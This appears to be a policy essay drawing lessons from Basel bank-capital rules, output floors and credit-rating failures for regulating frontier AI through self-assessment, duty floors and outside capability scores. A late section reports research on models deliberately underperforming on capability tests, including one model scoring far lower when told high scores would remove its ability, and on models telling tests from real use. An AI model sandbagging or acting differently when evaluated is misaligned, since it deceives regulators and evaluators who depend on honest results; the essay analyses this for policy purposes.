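Consider an invented developer with revenue of €1 billion a year. Its new model will bring in €5 million a week until a rival overtakes it on a date that the developer can't change, so every week of delay costs a week of sales. Permission to use its own assessment would change its obligations like this:

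| Obligation | Default track | With permission | Relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before release | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | €30 million |
| Outside testing | €3 million | €1 million | €2 million |
| Additional security controls | €10 million | €6 million | €4 million |
| Audits | €2 million | €1 million | €1 million |

The total relief is €37 million, and about four-fifths of it comes from releasing the model sooner. The proportions would be different for a model that customers kept using for years, or one that the developer used only internally. But where companies replace their models every few months, the main benefit of permission is probably an earlier release.

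Some of that time has nothing to do with safety. If three of the eight weeks are spent waiting for a testing slot or a reply from the regulator, hiring more staff would cut the default wait to five weeks. With every test kept, the value of the shorter wait off the default track would fall from €30 million to €15 million, so the developer would gain less from an optimistic assessment.

### A default that nobody leaves

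Getting permission would cost money as well. The developer would have to record its forecasts, document its methods and give the regulator access to its results. Suppose this costs €5 million. If the default track requires only a short report and some incident reporting, which together cost €1 million, no developer will apply.

The American state laws are close to this for developers with revenue below $500 million. If California let these developers leave the default track by using an approved assessment method, probably none would apply. This would be a problem if a model were dangerous, because its developer would have a strong incentive to keep default obligations that are lighter than the risk warrants.

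This problem gets worse over time as the developers of safer models leave the default track. Imagine four models on which a fully informed regulator would impose obligations costing €2 million, €4 million, €6 million and €8 million. The regulator can't tell them apart, so it sets the default at the average, €5 million. If permission to leave costs little and the assessments are honest, the developers of the two safest models leave. The remaining two models warrant obligations averaging €7 million, but their developers still face obligations of €5 million. As with the standardised banks and their risky mortgages, the default track now holds models that are more dangerous than the ones its rules were designed for.

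The regulator can respond by raising the default to €7 million. The developer of the €6 million model then has a reason to leave the default track too, and only the most dangerous model remains. If assessments are honest, this is a good outcome, because developers reveal information that they would not reveal under a more lenient default, and almost every model ends up with obligations that suit it.

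### A default that rewards optimism

But a harsh default also gives the developer of the €8 million model a reason to describe it as a €4 million one. Whether the developer does so depends on Blum's inequality, and the penalties in current AI laws look small by that standard.

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €30 million for the developer with €1 billion in revenue. If the same maximum applied to misleading assessments, and an honest assessment would have earned the developer no relief, a false one would be worth €37 million and cost at most €30 million. The developer would gain at least €7 million even if the regulator were certain to catch it. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than two days of the new model's sales at any likely exchange rate.

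A regulator could make the inequality hold by offering less. If permission shortened the wait by one week instead of six, the total relief would be €12 million, and a 40% chance of detection would be enough to deter a false assessment. The relief still has to cover the €5 million cost of applying, or honest developers won't bother. So the relief has to fit between two limits:

cost of permission ≤ relief ≤ chance of detection × penalty

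With a 40% chance of detection and a €30 million penalty, the relief can be from €5 million to €12 million. If the chance of detection is only 10%, the upper limit falls to €3 million, which is less than the cost of applying. No amount of relief would then attract honest developers without also tempting dishonest ones, so the regulator would do better to keep everyone on the default track until it could check assessments properly.

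This is another reason to treat claims about capability differently from claims about catastrophic risk. A regulator can rerun a hacking test and has a fair chance of catching a developer that understated the result. It has almost no chance of catching an understated estimate of catastrophic risk, so the relief it can safely offer for such an estimate is close to zero, however large the fine.

Losing permission is also a penalty. If a developer expects honest assessments to save it €12 million on each of its next three models, a suspension covering all three would cost it €36 million, more than the maximum fine in the example. But the threat of suspension deters only developers that could earn relief honestly, so it would not deter one whose models are all dangerous.

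The bank studies also suggest that companies short of money would be the most tempted to leave the default track. Banks with little capital reported the lowest risk, and a start-up that will run out of money unless it releases a model this quarter is in a similar position. It has a strong reason to release early and few assets to lose in fines or damages. A rich company has more to lose, but it may also have much more revenue depending on the release date. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger among AI developers.

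### Raising the chance of detection

German banks' interest rates were informative because the banks set them for their own commercial reasons. AI developers produce similar evidence. A company might tell a regulator that its model is poor at finding software flaws while its sales staff offer the model to customers as a security tool. It might report a low risk of theft while paying for much stronger protection than its assessment justifies. A regulator could ask for sales material, internal access rules and security budgets along with test results, and look for contradictions.

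Such evidence would need careful reading, because sales staff exaggerate and a cautious company may buy more security than it needs. A contradiction would be a good reason to rerun a test, but not enough by itself to withdraw permission.

The German banks' estimates went wrong mostly on new loans, after supervisors had found that the models worked and approved them. A developer could likewise win approval for a method that had accurately forecast its last five models, then change how it trains the sixth. If the method relied on a set of biology questions, the developer might leave similar material out of the training data and produce a model that scored poorly on the questions but was still good at the underlying work. It might do this deliberately, or its staff might just keep whichever training choices made approval easier. To detect either, the regulator would have to test some of the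 new models itself, with questions the developer had never seen.

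## Floors under self-assessment

A regulator that tests some models itself will catch more of the assessments that come out too low, but not all of them. A floor limits the harm from those it misses.

Regulators set both defaults and floors. A default applies to firms without permission to use their own assessments, while a floor limits how far firms with permission can reduce their obligations. For a €100 million loan to an unrated company, a bank without permission must hold the default €8 million of capital. If a bank with permission calculates that it needs only €2 million, a floor can require it to hold more.

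### The larger of two totals

The Basel Committee's 2017 reforms put an "output floor" under the total that a bank's models produce. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, a bank works out its risk-weighted assets twice, once with the methods its supervisor has approved and once with standardised methods only:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (modelled total) and (72.5% × standardised total)

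If the €100 million loan from the earlier example is the bank's whole portfolio, the bank's estimated risk weight of about 62% gives a modelled total of about €62 million. The standardised total is €100 million, and 72.5% of that is €72.5 million. The bank must use the larger of €62 million and €72.5 million. At 8%, the floor raises the requirement from just under €5 million to €5.8 million and cuts the relief from about €3 million to €2.2 million.

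No estimate can reduce this bank's capital requirement below €5.8 million. For a loan like this one, the formula gives a risk weight of 72.5% when the probability of default is about 0.7%. Estimates of 0.7%, 0.3% and 0.05% all lead to the same requirement, so the bank gains nothing by understating the probability further. Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated risk most for safe-looking companies like these.

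A real bank has thousands of loans, and the floor applies to their total. Suppose the bank adds a second €100 million loan with a modelled weight of 130% and a standard weight of 100%. The modelled total is now €192 million and the floor is €145 million, so the floor has no effect and the first loan keeps its 62% weight. A floor on the total catches a bank whose estimates are low across all its loans, but it can miss one that badly underestimates a few.

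### When the floor binds

If the floor is higher than the modelled total, the standard weights determine how much capital the bank needs, even though it has permission to use its models. In effect, the bank faces the default-track requirement reduced by 27.5%. Every further €100 million it lends to unrated companies adds €5.8 million to the requirement, whether the modelled weight is 20% or 150%.

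This brings back the problem with coarse rules. Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of loans like the first one, so its modelled total is €620 million and its floor is €725 million. Loans with a modelled weight of 150% would normally need €12 million of capital per €100 million lent. But each €100 million of them raises the floor by only €72.5 million, which adds €5.8 million to the capital the bank needs. The bank can make about €135 million of these loans at that lower rate before its modelled total reaches the floor.

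Because of the floor, a mistake in the standard weights affects both tracks. If the right weight for the unrated company were 85% instead of 100%, banks on the default track would be holding €8 million when €6.8 million was enough. The bank with permission would also be holding too much, because the correct weight would lower its floor to about 62%, level with its own estimate, and it would need just under €5 million instead of €5.8 million.

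A standard weight that is too low is more dangerous. Say a regulator assigns a 60% weight to a kind of loan that should have 120%, and a bank's model assigns 40%. The floor is 43.5%, so the bank holds about €3.5 million against €100 million of these loans when it should hold €9.6 million. A floor gives little protection when the rule and the model are wrong in the same direction, which can easily happen if both rely on data from the same years of low losses.

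### Limits on the inputs

The 2017 reforms also restricted the inputs banks can use in the formula. For company loans, the lowest probability of default that a bank may use rose from 0.03% to 0.05%. A bank that estimates its own loss given default can't go below 25% for an ordinary unsecured loan. For a loan with two and a half years to run, the two minimums give a risk weight of about 11%, or less than €1 million of capital per €100 million lent. These minimums rule out absurd estimates, but for unrated companies the output floor is a much tighter limit.

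The same reforms banned advanced IRB for large companies and other banks, and any IRB for shareholdings, but some of the changes lowered requirements. The committee cut the supervisor's figure for loss given default on unsecured company loans from 45% to 40% and dropped the 6% it had added to IRB requirements. The example loan would have been weighted at about 74% under the old rules. The new formula lowers this to 62%, and the output floor then raises it to 72.5%. For this one bank, the package changes the requirement by about €0.1 million.

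Banks seem to be using models less. Suade's *EU & UK Reg Roundup 30/06/26* (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority has noted a continued decline in loans and other exposures under IRB. The decline could come from the new restrictions, supervisors' tougher reviews or banks deciding that permission to use models is no longer worth its cost.

### Where countries stand in December 2026

The committee's members argued over the floor for so long that they finished the reforms a year late, according to PwC's *Output floor*. They disagreed about how far to trust internal models, and national regulators have since taken different approaches.

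| | Start of the floor | Level in December 2026 | Full level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel's schedule | January 2023 | 65% | 72.5% from January 2028 |
| European Union | January 2025 | 55% | 72.5% from January 2030, with some reliefs until the end of 2032 |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | Not yet in force | 72.5% from January 2030 |
| United States | An older rule applies | In effect 100% for the largest banks | Pending rules would replace the older one |

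The first row comes from the Basel Committee's *Transitional arrangements*. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland have also implemented the reforms, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*.

#### The European Union

The EU's temporary reliefs change the result in the loan example. Until the end of 2032, a bank can count a loan to an unrated company at 65% instead of 100% in its standardised total if its own estimate of the probability of default is at most 0.5%. The example loan just qualifies. Its floor is then 72.5% of 65%, or about 47%, so the floor won't affect the loan until 2033.

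This relief partly defeats the purpose of the floor, because the bank's own estimate helps set the limit on its estimates. It also creates a new boundary, so a bank that put the probability at 0.51% would have a reason to round down to keep the relief.

In 2024 the European Banking Authority (EBA) estimated that the reforms would raise banks' minimum requirement for Tier 1 capital, the better-quality kind, by 7.8% once fully applied in 2033. The floor was one of the two main causes. Across the whole EU, banks were only €0.9 billion short of the capital they would need. The increase may arrive abruptly, though. The Risk.net article *EU banks set for 6.7% capital hike on output floor tweaks removal* reports an EBA analysis of what could happen as the reliefs expire between 2030 and 2033.

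#### The United Kingdom

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its final Basel 3.1 rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, except for the new rules on internal models of trading risk, which start in 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026). The PRA had delayed the start by a year to see what the United States would do, but it shortened the phase-in to keep the final date of January 2030, according to MNI's *PRA delays Basel 3.1 implementation to January 2027* (2025).

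#### The United States

American rules already have a stricter floor than Basel's. The largest banks calculate their capital requirements under both the standardised approach and their own models, and must meet the higher one, as Moore & Van Allen's *Capital recalibration* explains. A large American bank would therefore need at least €8 million for the example loan, however low its own estimate.

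In March 2026 the three federal banking regulators proposed to drop this double calculation. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the largest banks would follow a single "expanded risk-based approach" and could no longer use their own models for credit risk. An output floor would then have no modelled total for loans to limit.

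Under the proposal, banks would keep internal models for trading risk. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, describes a new standardised method for this risk as a "credible fallback". Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr objected that the proposal falls well short of Basel's standards on trading risk, citing the output floor as an example (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Keeping models for trading and dropping them for loans makes some sense. A bank learns every trading day whether its losses exceeded its forecast, which gives it about 250 results a year. It may wait a decade to learn whether its default estimates hold up in a recession. But a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence about the worst ones, so a floor would still be useful for trading risk.

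The rules weren't final in early December. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*). The board scheduled the vote for 10 December (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

### Is the floor too blunt?

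Banks that specialise in safe lending have the best reason to object to the floor. A mortgage bank's models, built on decades of low losses, might give its loans a risk weight of 12%. Basel's standard weight for a typical mortgage worth 60% to 80% of the home's value is 30%, so the floor is 21.75%. The bank's capital requirement per €100 million of mortgages rises from €0.96 million to €1.74 million, an increase of about 80%, even if its estimates are accurate. A more mixed bank with the same mortgages might need no extra capital, because its riskier loans keep its modelled total above the floor.

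Supporters can answer that very low estimates also deserve the most suspicion. The German evidence supports them for company loans, but it doesn't cover mortgages, where a bank has many more borrowers and a much better chance of estimating accurately. The complaint seems fair for a specialist with a long record. Regulators could address it by lowering the standard weight for the safest mortgages, which would help banks on both tracks.

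The floor may also discourage banks from building good models. If a bank has €1,000 million of loans like the example, and shareholders' money costs eight percentage points more than debt, using its own models would save it about €2.4 million a year without the floor and €1.8 million with it. If the models cost €2 million a year to run, the floor would make them cost more than they save. A bank ten times larger would still save about €18 million a year with the floor, so it would keep its models.

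But the floor reduces the reward for a biased model as well as for an accurate one, and a bank needs decent estimates anyway to decide whom to lend to and what to charge. The floor also narrows the gap between the tracks. In the earlier example of two borrowers, the safer company's loan needed €4.8 million less capital at an IRB bank than at a standardised one. At an IRB bank where the floor binds, the difference is €2.2 million, so safe borrowers have less reason to gather at the big banks. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026) makes a related argument, defending the floor as a step towards a more level playing field.

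On balance, the case for a floor is good where low estimates are hard to check, but weaker where there is a long record. Almost nobody in AI has a long record, which favors floors there.

### Duties that no permission can lift

The EU's procedure for rebutting the compute presumption sets a default but no floor, because a provider that succeeds is freed from all the systemic-risk duties. The EU Code of Practice's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models is closer to a floor, because it removes only the requirement for outside evaluation of one risk.

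A regulator can decide which duties should remain under any permission by asking whether each would still work if the developer's assessment were wrong. Incident reporting clearly would, because the reports are one of the main ways to discover that an assessment was wrong. A regulator that waived them would learn least about the developers it had misjudged. The duty is also a small burden for developers of harmless models, who will have few serious incidents to report.

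Securing the model's weights passes the test for a different reason, which is that theft can't be undone. A developer that wrongly skips a biology evaluation can run it a month later and add filters, but nobody can recall stolen weights, and the thief can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Security is expensive, however, so the requirement that can't be waived should probably cover only a minimum level. In the earlier invented case, security controls cost €10 million on the default track and €6 million with permission. The regulator could make the €6 million package the minimum and base any further requirements on the developer's tier.

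It makes more sense to waive a trial in which novices attempt the steps of a biological attack. Such a trial is expensive and reveals little about a model that already fails the simplest biology questions. If the developer has a good record of forecasting results in biology, its forecast can reasonably replace the trial.

A developer can't publish a model's weights and also keep them secret, so a security duty that nobody can waive would ban open release of every model under the rules, including the harmless ones. If the duty ended at publication, a developer could escape it by publishing. It would make more sense to end the duty only when the regulator has confirmed that the model belongs in a low tier. The developer's own assessment wouldn't be enough, because a mistaken release couldn't be undone.

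### A limit on how far a model can move

A regulator can also limit how many capability tiers a developer's assessment can lower a model. For example, tiers 1 to 4 might carry duties that cost €2 million, €5 million, €12 million and €25 million. If a rule places a new model in tier 4 and the developer's tests put it in tier 1, a one-tier limit places it in tier 3. If the developer is right, it pays €10 million more than it would in tier 1. If the model belongs in tier 4, it has the safeguards of tier 3 instead of almost none.

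The regulator has to measure any reduction from the tier that the rule assigns, not from the tier of the developer's previous model. Otherwise the developer could move one model from tier 4 to tier 3, argue that the next is no more dangerous and move it to tier 2, and reach tier 1 with the third. The limit on reductions should also apply to each kind of risk separately, so that a developer can't use a cautious assessment of hacking risk to offset an optimistic one of biological risk.

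Like Basel's floor, this limit works only as well as the default it starts from. If compute sets the default, the virus-designing model trained with 10^24 FLOP starts in the lowest tier, and a limit on moving down has no effect. An outdated model from an inefficient developer might start in tier 4 and be unable to drop below tier 3, however weak it is. The regulator could correct this by running its own tests and lowering the tier further, a remedy banks don't have. Supervisors would struggle to re-estimate the risk of thousands of loans, but an AI regulator might have only a few dozen models to consider.

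### What could 72.5% mean?

Basel's floor can be a single percentage because every risk is converted to the same unit. An AI developer's duties have no common unit, and the obvious substitutes work badly.

One option is to set the floor on cost. The default track would have cost the invented developer that gained €37 million from permission €55 million, including eight weeks of lost sales. With permission, its costs are €18 million, or 33% of that amount. A floor of 72.5% would raise its required costs to about €39.9 million. The developer could meet the floor by delaying the release another four and a half weeks without doing any testing in that time, which would cost it €22 million and make nobody safer.

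Capital doesn't have this problem because the same capital that burdens the bank also protects the public. A euro that the bank holds because of a mortgage can also cover a loss on a company loan, whereas an extra audit can't make up for stolen model weights.

A floor based on the number of duties is no better. A developer with eleven duties could meet a 72.5% floor by keeping eight that mostly involve paperwork and dropping outside testing, security and incident reporting.

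Setting the minimum as a percentage of the default works for a single duty that comes in amounts. If the default is eight weeks of testing, the minimum would be 5.8 weeks. If it is four audits a year, the minimum would be three after rounding up. Incident reporting doesn't come in amounts, so the regulator has to either keep it whole or let developers drop it.

An AI floor would therefore look more like Basel's minimum inputs than its output floor. Each duty would have its own minimum, and a developer could not make up for falling short on one by exceeding another. Since the Basel Committee needed years to agree on a single number, an AI regulator would probably find it hard to defend the dozen that this approach requires.

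The regulator could take some of those numbers from developers' forecasting records. If a developer's forecasts for its last ten models were never more than one tier too low, the regulator could place its next model one tier above the forecast, enough to cover every past error. Ten models is a small sample, though. A developer whose forecasts were at least two tiers too low a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten models without such a miss.

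## Credit ratings as a precedent for third-party AI capability scores

A developer needs years to build a forecasting record, so a regulator may prefer to rely on somebody outside the company. If an independent body produced a capability score, a number that summarises how capable a model is, a regulator could use it to place models in tiers on the default track without judging each developer's methods. Bank supervisors tried something like this in 2004, when Basel II let private rating agencies determine the risk weights of many loans to companies.

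### How a rating became a risk weight

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and gives it a grade. The best is AAA, followed by AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades, with plus and minus signs for steps in between. Basel II converted the grades for companies into weights:

| Rating | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | €1.6 million |
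| A+ to A− | 50% | €4 million |
| BBB+ to BB− | 100% | €8 million |
| Below BB− | 150% | €12 million |
| No rating | 100% | €8 million |

The last two rows give weak companies a perverse incentive to stay unrated. If an agency would grade a company B, the company's bank needs €12 million of capital with the rating but only €8 million without it, although the loan is equally risky either way. If shareholders' money costs eight percentage points more than debt, the rating adds €320,000 a year to the bank's costs, which the bank will probably pass on to the company.

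Basel II told supervisors to raise the risk weight for unrated companies if the default record in their country justified it. But in many countries agencies rated only a small number of mostly large companies, according to *Basel IV* (2018), and all the others kept their Basel I weight of 100%. Raising every unrated company to 150% would have increased the capital required for those loans by half, and most of the borrowers were ordinary small businesses. To avoid that, the committee accepted that companies rated below BB− would have a higher weight than companies with no rating. The final Basel III rules still give 150% to companies below BB− and 100% to most unrated ones.

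### How agencies are recognised and paid

The BIS explains that banks could use an agency's ratings only if their national supervisor had recognised the agency. Basel II listed six criteria for recognition: objectivity, independence, transparency, disclosure, resources and credibility.

The supervisor also decided which weight each agency's grades would receive. BIS describes this mapping as using both qualitative and quantitative factors. The main quantitative test was the share of companies in a grade that defaulted within three years. The benchmark was about 0.1% for AAA and AA, 1% for BBB and 20% for B. If the default rate for an agency's BBB companies stayed at 5%, the supervisor could treat its BBB as equivalent to another agency's BB.

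Investors once paid for credit ratings by subscribing to the agencies' manuals, but since the early 1970s the borrower has usually paid. The borrower can also see its rating privately before deciding whether to buy it (Lee and Schantl, 2017), so an agency that gives a harsh rating may lose the fee.

### What went wrong with ratings

#### Shopping for the best grade

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009) models a market in which borrowers can buy the best rating on offer and suppress the rest. An agency in the model weighs the fee for a generous rating against the business it will lose if the debt defaults and investors stop trusting its ratings. In a boom few borrowers default, so the agency is less likely to be caught and more likely to understate the risk.

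They find that two agencies can serve investors worse than one. When there are two, a borrower can hide the worse rating, and investors who see only the better one overestimate the borrower's quality. A borrower that dislikes its rating can't do this if there is no other agency to rate it.

Basel II had a rule for loans with several ratings, but borrowers could still shop for ratings. If two agencies disagreed, the bank used the higher risk weight. If there were three or more ratings, the bank took the two lowest risk weights and used the higher of those. A company with one rating that carried a 100% risk weight and another that carried 50% was therefore weighted at 100%. If it bought a third rating that also carried 50%, its risk weight fell to 50%, and its bank needed €4 million of capital per €100 million lent instead of €8 million.

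In the later version of their paper, Bolton and colleagues identify three problems: agencies want business, borrowers can choose which ratings to buy, and some investors take ratings at face value. A regulator who writes ratings into a capital formula acts like those investors, because the formula gives a rating the same weight however the borrower obtained it.

#### Ratings that are valuable because a rule rewards them

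A bank that lends €100 million needs €6.4 million less capital at a risk weight of 20% than at 100%. At the same funding costs as before, that saves it €512,000 a year, whether or not the rating contains any information. Christian Opp, Marcus Opp and Milton Harris modelled how this kind of regulatory reward affects ratings in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (2013). In the model, a modest reward can make ratings either more or less informative. If the reward is large enough, the agency's most profitable choice is to stop investigating borrowers and sell high grades to investors who want the capital relief.

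Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan measured how a rating's legal status affects borrowing costs. In February 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, so its ratings began to count under American investment rules. Dominion had already been rating many of the same companies, so investors knew its opinions. After certification, companies that Dominion rated higher than the other agencies did could borrow at interest rates about 0.39 percentage points lower for each step of difference. On €100 million of debt, one step saves about €390,000 a year. The effect was larger near the boundary between "investment grade" (BBB− and above) and lower ratings, which many rules use as a cutoff.

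#### Departures from the agency's own model

In the years before the 2007–09 crisis, banks packaged debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and divided each into slices. The top slice lost money only after losses had wiped out the others, so an agency could rate it AAA even if the underlying debts were weak. Banks made more money when the AAA slice was larger.

John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared a leading agency's ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. The agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its model supported. It made larger adjustments for CDOs that did worse in the model, and it later downgraded the CDOs with large adjustments more severely. Adjustments can be legitimate, since analysts may know something that the model leaves out, but if these analysts had useful extra information, the pattern should have been the reverse.

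The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Much of this was honest error, as the agencies underestimated how many American homeowners would default at the same time. Several agencies made the same mistake, so collecting more ratings wouldn't have helped investors much.

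#### Competition

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded from the late 1990s. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that where Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This fits the theory that agencies compete for borrowers by giving generous ratings.

The finding is disputed. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang later argued that Fitch had grown more in some industries than in others, and that the link between its growth and generous ratings disappears once researchers account for differences between industries. The safest reading is that competition among agencies that borrowers pay does not fix rating inflation and may worsen it.

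### Where ratings worked

Ratings of ordinary companies have a much better record. In Standard & Poor's figures since 1981, well under 1% of companies rated A or higher defaulted within five years, compared with about one in six of those rated B and nearly half of those rated CCC or lower. The agencies misjudged some famous companies, such as Enron, but over four decades they have ranked companies by default risk in roughly the right order.

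Credit rating agencies were paid the same way for rating companies and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), but they rated companies well and CDOs badly, so payment can't be the whole explanation. An agency has thousands of companies as customers, so losing one matters little, whereas a few banks brought it most of the CDOs. It also had decades of company defaults to learn from, while CDOs were new, and their designers could adjust each one until it just passed the agency's test.

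AI models look more like CDOs in all of these respects. A handful of developers train most of the leading models, nobody has a long record of outcomes, and a developer can adjust a model to a test before anyone outside the company sees the model.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to find every regulation that relied on credit ratings and replace those references with another standard of creditworthiness.

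The rule for company loans became coarser after Congress removed the flawed agency ratings, because the banking regulators couldn't agree on a good substitute. Their 2013 rules gave nearly every company a risk weight of 100%, whether an agency rated it AAA or B, which brought back the cherry-picking problem of Basel I.

Basel kept ratings but requires banks to check them through due diligence, which can only raise a risk weight. In countries that don't allow ratings, a bank can use a 65% risk weight for a company it judges able to pay its debts even in bad times, as long as the company or its parent has securities listed on a recognised exchange. A listing is a weak indicator of risk, but a bank can't easily manipulate it.

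From 2009, American insurance regulators hired two investment firms, PIMCO and later BlackRock, to assess the mortgage securities that insurers held, instead of using credit ratings. Insurers could no longer choose the assessor, which removed one source of leniency, but the regulators introduced another. Becker and Marcus Opp calculated that in 2012 insurers needed about $3.7 billion of capital for these securities, compared with $19.4 billion under the old system. They traced the fall mainly to the lenient way the new rules used the assessments rather than to the assessments themselves.

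### The AI scores on offer

No law yet assigns duties according to an outside capability score. These are the main candidates:

| Score | What it measures | Error | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | General ability across dozens of benchmarks | Usually a few points | Donors, and some commissions from AI companies |
| METR time horizon | Length of software task a model can complete | Very wide for the best models | Donors |
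| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Average result on a set of tests | Under 1%, by the company's estimate | Customers for its data and private benchmarking |
| Tests by the British and American government institutes | Dangerous abilities and the strength of safeguards | Varies by test | Taxpayers |

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its index, in collaboration with researchers at Google DeepMind, to compare models that have taken different tests. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using a formula of this form:

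expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% and one with 130 about 27%. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Leading models therefore gained about 1.4 points a month over that period, so an error of three points equals about two months of progress.

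Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself and takes other results from elsewhere, including developers, who can choose which results to publish. Its index, like any single index, would also miss the virus-designing model.

Epoch has had its own payment controversy. In January 2025 it acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch said the company had agreed not to. But anyone comparing OpenAI's results with a competitor's would have wanted to know about the funding and access.

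#### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long experts take, at which the model succeeds half the time. This is easier to interpret than points on an index, but much less precise. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval is this wide largely because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model's limits.

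The result also depends on the success rate that METR chooses. Opus 4.5's horizon for an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, slightly shorter than that of an OpenAI model it clearly beat at 50%. The 80% figure is probably more useful to a business that wants reliable work. For hacking, even a 10% success rate may be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying.

METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

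#### Artificial Analysis

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on ability, speed and price. The January 2026 version of its index averaged ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. Its staff run the tests themselves under the same conditions for every model, which prevents developers from reporting only their best results.

The small margin of error means that repeating the same tests would give nearly the same score, but it doesn't show that they are the right tests. When the company introduced the January version, it replaced several tests that had become too easy, and the top score dropped from 73 to about 50 even though no model had got worse. If a law had put models scoring above 60 in a strict tier, the change would have left no models in that tier.

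#### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models for the abilities that regulators worry about most, such as helping with biological weapons and hacking. Both can use classified information, and the British institute has a budget of about £66 million a year. Neither publishes a single score that a law could adopt, and both have relied on voluntary agreements for early access to models.

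Public funding doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The American centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology abroad. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation that ranked models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek well behind American ones. The ranking may be entirely right, and American models also did better in other tests, but a foreign developer has reason to prefer an evaluator with no domestic industry to promote.

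### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

The best-documented case of selective submission concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, producing a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh, Sara Hooker and colleagues, found that the site let a few large developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

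Testing many versions raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. If each measured rating has a random error of about 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that their policy was public and that new votes after release correct the rating. This reply answers much of the objection for a model that stays on the site, but launch announcements use the first ranking. Several of the researchers who raised the objection worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised.

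Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, but the version it released to the public came 32nd.

These developers wanted high scores, as borrowers do, but a developer would want low ones if scores determined its safety duties. A capable model can do badly on a test far more easily than a weak model can do well. Researchers led by Teun van der Weij showed in 2024 that they could make language models fail questions about dangerous knowledge while answering ordinary questions normally.

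A model may also do this without being told to fail. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), the evaluator Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test along with a document stating that any model scoring above 50% would have its arithmetic ability removed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when the document rewarded high scores. The set-up was artificial, but a capability tier works in much the same way, since restrictions follow when a model passes a certain score.

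Models can often tell a test from real use, too. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and human judges 0.92. Recognising a test removes the main obstacle to behaving differently in one, though it doesn't prove that a model does so.

As Kaplan argued, a developer that makes its model score badly also makes it harder to sell. This discourages developers from deliberately lowering scores for programming, but not for biological weapons, because no customer pays for ability in that area. Third-party scores are therefore most trustworthy where the dangerous ability is close to one that companies sell.

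### Who approves and pays AI evaluators

Two California laws from September 2026, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), set rules for outside evaluators. Anthropic (2026) made its own suggestions in a June policy framework, but its later draft bill handled the matter differently, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

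| | Approval | Payment | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | A state agency designates expert evaluators, using criteria due by January 2028 | The developer may pay market rates | Payment can't depend on the result |
| AB 1405 | Auditors must register with the state from January 2029 | The developer may pay a reasonable fee | Auditors can't review their own work |
| Anthropic's framework | Possibly a licence | Government or pooled industry money | Officials could rate evaluators and assign them at random |
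| Anthropic's draft bill | Registration with the Commerce Department | The developer may pay | Payment can't affect independence |

Both California laws let the developer choose and pay its evaluator, the arrangement that caused trouble in credit ratings. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but the evaluator still has a financial reason to be lenient. If a developer pays it €2 million a year and would switch to another evaluator after a harsh report, the evaluator could lose €8 million over the next four years by reporting honestly.

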